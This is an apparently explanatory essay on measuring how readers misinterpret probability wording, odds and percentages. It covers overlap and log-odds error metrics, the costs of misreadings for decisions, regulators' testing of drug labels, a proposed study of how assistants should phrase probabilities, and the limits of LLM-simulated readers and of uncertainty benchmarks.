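Official scales define a word by a range, so researchers often ask readers for a range as well. Suppose an analyst writes "very unlikely", which means 5–20% on the American intelligence scale, and a reader takes it to mean 1–15%. The two ranges share the 10 points between 5% and 15%. Wintle and colleagues divided the shared part by the whole span that the two ranges cover together:

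overlap = 10 / (20 − 1) = 52.6%

Mandel and Irwin, in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, divided it by the width of the reader's own range:

overlap = 10 / (15 − 1) = 71.4%

The two formulas disagree most about precise readers.

| Reader's range for "very unlikely" | Wintle and colleagues | Mandel and Irwin |
|---|---|---|
| 5–20% | 100% | 100% |
| 1–15% | 52.6% | 71.4% |
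| 10–12% | 13.3% | 100% |
| 0–100% | 15% | 15% |
| 25–30% | 0% | 0% |
| 85–95% | 0% | 0% |

Wintle and colleagues' formula gives readers credit for reproducing the ranges in the official table, while Mandel and Irwin's gives them credit for staying within those ranges. The second seems fairer, because an analyst who writes "very unlikely" means that the estimate falls somewhere in the range, not that it covers the whole range.

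When Mandel and Irwin rescored the original answers, average overlap rose from 66% to 82% for readers who saw the range in brackets and from 32% to 51% for those with no guide. The order of the formats hardly changed. The formula accounts for only part of the increase, because the two teams also handled bad data differently. When a reader gave a maximum for "unlikely" but no minimum, Wintle and colleagues recorded the minimum as zero, assuming the reader had left the slider at its starting position. Mandel and Irwin treated it as missing. Having readers type their answers would have avoided the problem.

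Neither formula measures how wrong an answer is. A reader who answers 25–30% is close and one who answers 85–95% has the meaning backwards, but both score zero.

### A common scale for small and large probabilities

Measuring the gap between the intended and received probabilities in percentage points works within a narrow band of probabilities but misleads when researchers compare fields. A patient who hears 2% as 18% and an official who hears 60% as 76% are both off by 16 points, but the patient thinks the event is nine times as likely as it is, while the official thinks it is about a quarter more likely.

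Log-odds show the difference:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

log-odds error = | log-odds of the received probability − log-odds of the intended one |

| Intended | Received | Error in points | Log-odds error | Odds wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 16 | 2.4 | 11 |
| 60% | 76% | 16 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 40% (3/2 against) | 60% (3/2 in favour) | 20 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 10% (+900) | 90% (−900) | 80 | 4.4 | 81 |
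| 0.04% ("rare") | 18% | 18 | 6.3 | 550 |

The last row uses the average answer of the Leeds heart patients. A real study should calculate each reader's error and then take the median, because a few extreme answers can produce an average of 18%. It should also report whether readers' answers were too high or too low, since the two kinds of error would otherwise cancel out.

The factor in the last column works like a likelihood ratio. Misreading 2% as 18% shifts a reader's odds slightly more than a positive mammogram does, even though the reader has no new evidence.

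One drawback of log-odds is that they are infinite at 0% and 100%, so researchers have to replace those answers with slightly less extreme ones. The replacement they choose can greatly change the measured error. If the intended probability is 30%, recording an answer of 0% as 0.5% gives an error of 4.4, while recording it as 0.01% gives 8.4. Researchers should fix the replacement in advance and report how many people gave such answers. They also need an answer format that allows small numbers. On a slider with whole percentages, someone who correctly understood 0.04% would have to choose 0% or 1%.

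### Errors that a distance can miss

A reader who reads a 45% chance as 55% makes a small log-odds error of 0.4 but may back the less likely outcome. Researchers should therefore separately count answers on the wrong side of 50%. Answers of exactly 50% need their own category, since some people use "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea.

Readers can also put two risks in the wrong order, for example by thinking that 1 in 400 is a bigger risk than 1 in 300. With several messages, the natural measure is the share of pairs that a reader puts in the wrong order. This is more lenient than requiring the whole list to be in order, a test that most British readers of the climate panel's seven terms failed. Someone who swaps two neighbouring terms fails that test but gets only one of the 21 possible pairs wrong.

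To identify readers who have the right number but the wrong reference class, researchers have to ask what the percentage is a share of, preferably in an open question before a multiple-choice one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) recommends backing up closed questions with open ones because someone guessing will get a yes-or-no question right half the time.

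### What a misreading costs

Some small misreadings of a probability lead to serious mistakes, while some large ones don't affect the reader's decision. A researcher can measure the effect of a misreading by using the intended probability to calculate the expected results of the reader's choice and the best choice, then comparing the two.

**A patient's treatment.** A drug gives a patient 10 extra days of good health a year on average, but a possible side effect would take away 100 days. Taking the drug makes sense if the chance of the side effect is below 10 / 100, or 10%. The doctor means 2%, but the patient understands it as 18% and refuses. Taking the drug would have given the patient 10 − (0.02 × 100) = 8 extra days on average.

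Suppose moving supplies away from a border costs $2 million, and losing them in an attack would cost $10 million. Moving them makes sense if the chance of an attack is above 20%. An analyst who thinks the chance is 30% writes "unlikely", which an official takes to mean 15%, so the official leaves the supplies where they are. At the analyst's 30%, the expected loss from leaving them is $3 million, compared with the $2 million cost of moving them.

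An assistant gives a horse's odds as "3 to 2", meaning 3 to 2 against, or a 40% chance of winning. A bettor reads this as 3 to 2 in favour, or 60%. A bookmaker is offering decimal odds of 2.00, which break even at 50%, so the bettor stakes £100. With a 40% chance of collecting £200, the bet returns £80 on average, an expected loss of £20.

Days, dollars and pounds are not comparable, but each cost can be divided by the amount that depends on the event: the 100 days, the $10 million and the £200 payout. The result has a simple form. If the reader's threshold for acting lies between the intended and received probabilities,

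relative cost = | intended probability − threshold |

and otherwise the cost is zero.

| Reader | Threshold | Intended | Received | Log-odds error | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| patient | 10% | 2% | 18% | 2.4 | 0.08 |
| official | 20% | 30% | 15% | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| bettor | 50% | 40% | 60% | 0.8 | 0.10 |

The patient's misreading is by far the largest in log-odds but causes a slightly smaller loss than the others. If the patient had heard 9%, the log-odds error would still have been 1.6, twice the bettor's, but it would have caused no loss.

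This calculation also gives the best argument for measuring errors in percentage points. If readers' thresholds were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, interpreting 2% as 18% and interpreting 60% as 76% would each change 16% of decisions, and the changed decisions would do the same harm on average. But few patients would accept a 60% chance of a serious side effect. When thresholds cluster at low probabilities, as they usually do for serious harms, errors there change more decisions.

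The loss caused by a misreading can't replace the other measures, because a reader may misread a probability and still choose correctly by luck. The patient who hears 2% as 9% makes the right choice about this drug, but the same error could lead to the wrong choice about the next. A study should report the log-odds error to show how badly people misread a message, and the loss to show how much the misreading harmed their decisions.

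### How regulators test medicine labels

The FDA advises drug companies to choose a label's most important messages before testing it and to set a target for the share of people who must understand each one. The target for each message should depend on how much harm misunderstanding it could do. A label passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above the target, so 85% correct in a small sample may not be enough for a target of 80%. The sample must include people who read poorly.

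Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, uses much smaller tests. Under its *User Testing Policy on Patient Information Leaflets for Parallel Importers* (2019), 90% of literate adults should be able to find a piece of information, and 90% of those should understand it, or 81% overall. In practice, 8 out of 10 participants must succeed on each question. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Developing standards for labelling dispensed medicines* (2021) lists this 90% rule as the industry standard.

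With only ten people, the result depends heavily on luck. A question that only 60% of the public could answer would pass about one time in six. Such tests are better for finding faults than for proving that a leaflet works. Companies are supposed to revise and retest a leaflet that fails.

Readers can have trouble finding information as well as understanding it. Yang and colleagues describe a study of three European leaflets in which people located only 75% of the topics but understood about 90% of what they found. A probability can also be hard to find in the middle of a long chatbot answer, so some test questions should require readers to find it themselves.

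The MHRA also requires each question to pass on its own, because a good average can hide a dangerous failure. In an American test of a label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, 95.8% of 710 people recognised a suspected overdose, 98.2% knew to give the first dose and 90.3% knew to call emergency services immediately. Those results average 95%, but only 81.1% of people got the whole sequence right, so almost one in five might have made a mistake in an emergency. A contraceptive pill label scored at least 95% on 20 of its 22 messages, but 11% of people missed the warning for anyone who had ever had a blood clot.

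The same can happen with probabilities. Suppose 95 of 100 readers understand +900 correctly and the other five drop the sign. The median log-odds error is zero and the average is only 0.2, yet five readers think a 10% chance is a 90% chance. Yang and colleagues propose that regulators name "must-pass" messages in advance. For a probability, the direction of the odds and the reference class are good candidates.

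People who pass such a test may still act incorrectly. The FDA warns that comprehension results do not predict how consumers will use a drug, and it relies on separate studies for that.

### A randomized study of assistants

One experiment could combine these measures to test how an assistant should state a probability. Each participant would read four short answers from an assistant, about a medical treatment, a political event, the weather and a football match. The intended probabilities would be 2%, 15%, 60% and 90%, assigned to the subjects at random so that no subject always had the lowest probability.

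Researchers would randomly assign each person to one of six formats, because someone who saw several might learn to translate between them:

- a percentage
- a frequency out of 100
- odds, with the direction stated
- the probability word usual in that field
- the word with the percentage
- the percentage with the frequency.

The study would recruit 1,800 members of the public, 1,800 health professionals and 1,800 regular bettors, groups with different numerical conventions. Each format would be tested on 300 people from each group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 70% of readers understand one format correctly and 80% understand another. Intelligence analysts are harder to recruit, so 300 of them could test just two formats, enough to detect differences of about 15 percentage points.

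It would be most useful to learn whether people do better with their own field's convention. Researchers could test this by comparing how odds affect bettors' performance with how they affect everyone else's. Comparing two differences requires about twice as many people for the same precision, so this test might have to pool each person's four answers.

The choice of outcomes matters as much as the sample, because the best format can vary with the outcome. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), part of the Making Numbers Meaningful project, sorts the outcomes of format studies into ten kinds, including recall, calculation, trust and preference. In one large study, people answered questions about the difference between two risks better with percentages than with frequencies, but strong evidence shows that such differences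 are easier to *calculate* from frequencies. The reviewers also had to merge "finding a number" with "remembering a number", because many studies did not report whether participants could still see the text.

A sensible order for the questions would be:

1. a decision with a known threshold and a small payment that depends on it
2. the probability the assistant meant, as a number out of 1,000
3. what that number is a share of, first in the reader's own words
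4. which of two events is more likely
5. the reader's own estimate of the chance
6. the probability again a week later, without the text.

People make the decision before they are asked for a number, so that the request doesn't prompt them to think about one. Asking for a number out of 1,000 makes it only slightly harder to copy "15%" without understanding it. Numerical formats still have an unfair advantage on the number question, which is another reason to include the decision.

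A reader would pass if the odds they understood were within a factor of two of the intended odds, on the right side of 50%, and applied to the right reference class. For a 15% chance, any answer from about 8% to 26% would be close enough. The factor of two is arbitrary, so the researchers should choose it before they see the data and also report the errors themselves.

### Can models stand in for readers?

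Recruiting thousands of people is slow, whereas a language model can simulate a thousand readers in minutes. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) tested whether models can replace human participants in an experiment called Rel-A.I. In the original experiment, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer, with a phrase showing how certain the AI was, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on it 83–90% of the time after strongly confident phrases and 6–15% of the time after weakly confident ones.

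Some of the simulated readers were useless. One small model looked up every answer, and another relied on the AI at least 66% of the time even after the weakest phrases. The best of the larger models missed the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. It also misjudged the differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, by 8.3 points, which is worse than the 4.6-point error from assuming that the subject makes no difference. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with 50 new people would give an error of about 3.5 points.

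All the models were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, far behind today's best, and the comparison used only 50 people. Newer models may do better, but a model that understands probabilities well could be a poor substitute for people who don't. It will rarely reverse the odds or mistake a 30% chance of rain for rain during 30% of the day unless it is told to, and then the misreading comes from the researcher.

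Real readers also differ from one another more than simulated ones do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks and found the simulators more uniform, more cooperative and often more generous in their ratings. Uniformity is a serious flaw here because a format can suit the average reader and still mislead many others. Simulators may also be worst at representing the people most at risk of misunderstanding. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users were least reliable as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American English.

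*SimulatorArena* (2025) provides more favourable evidence. Simulators given profiles of real users rated assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.7. Those ratings concerned mathematics tutoring and help with writing documents, not what readers took a statement to mean.

In experiments more generally, models often get the direction of an effect right. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that some models did so while others distorted the effect's size. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe a test on 156 published studies in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A simulation could easily show that patients see 5% and 5 in 100 as different risks when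 good studies found no difference.

Hullman and colleagues see two legitimate uses. Researchers can use simulated readers to find confusing questions and choose which formats to test on people. They can also combine a small human sample with a large simulated one and correct for the gap between them. In the simplest version:

corrected average = average of all simulated answers + average of (human answer − simulated answer) where both exist

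If 10,000 simulated readers interpret "likely" as 80% on average, but 200 people give answers that average 7 points lower than the simulations of the same cases, the corrected average is 73%. The correction removes the simulators' bias if the 200 cases are representative. It improves on the human sample alone only to the extent that simulated answers correlate with people's answers.

### What existing benchmarks leave out

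Developers already measure how well models express uncertainty, but mostly without involving readers. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty, all meant to help users decide when to trust the model. The methods relied on 22 common benchmarks, 15 of them multiple-choice. Only two of the benchmarks used questions that people would find hard and might ask an assistant, and none involved decisions with serious consequences.

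Only one of the 22 benchmarks deliberately included questions without a single right answer, so forecasts are almost absent. A model can do well on these benchmarks without having to give a forecast such as a 15% chance that a patient will return to hospital.

Devic and colleagues argue that researchers should test whether people make better decisions with a model's uncertainty than without it. Better calibration doesn't guarantee better decisions, and in one study people did better with deliberately uncalibrated advice. They answer the objection that technical groundwork should come first by saying that research on explaining AI decisions began the same way, and changed direction only after experiments showed that explanations sometimes made people perform worse. They also defend the cost of human studies, arguing that failed products cost more, and cite a hospital tool for detecting sepsis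 that performed poorly and lost clinicians' trust.

The sepsis tool is a weak example, since better wording would not have fixed its poor predictions. A more direct answer is that these studies are not very expensive. If the experiment above took ten minutes and paid £12 an hour, paying its 5,700 participants would cost about £11,000, plus extra for professionals and the follow-up.

A test of people's decisions also can't replace a test of understanding, because a reader who misinterprets a model's inaccurate probability can still make the right decision if the two errors cancel out. Scoring the decision against the intended probability, as in the three examples above, avoids this problem.

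*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how nine models, including GPT-5.4, use probability words. For each simulated prediction about floods, cancer, restaurants or another subject, the models chose one of seven terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They usually chose the same term for the same prediction, but scored lower on calibration, which measures whether stronger terms go with higher probabilities.

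That score depends only on order. Suppose a model used the seven terms like this:

| Probability | Term |
|---|---|
| 5% | exceptionally unlikely |
| 15% | very unlikely |
| 25% | unlikely |
| 35% | about as likely as not |
| 45% | likely |
| 55% | very likely |
| 65% and above | virtually certain |

It would get full marks because every term is in the right order, but it would mislead almost everyone. The round-trip test that Petridis and colleagues used has the same weakness. Neither benchmark covers odds, betting prices or likelihood ratios, and neither checks whether a reader knows what the number is a probability of.
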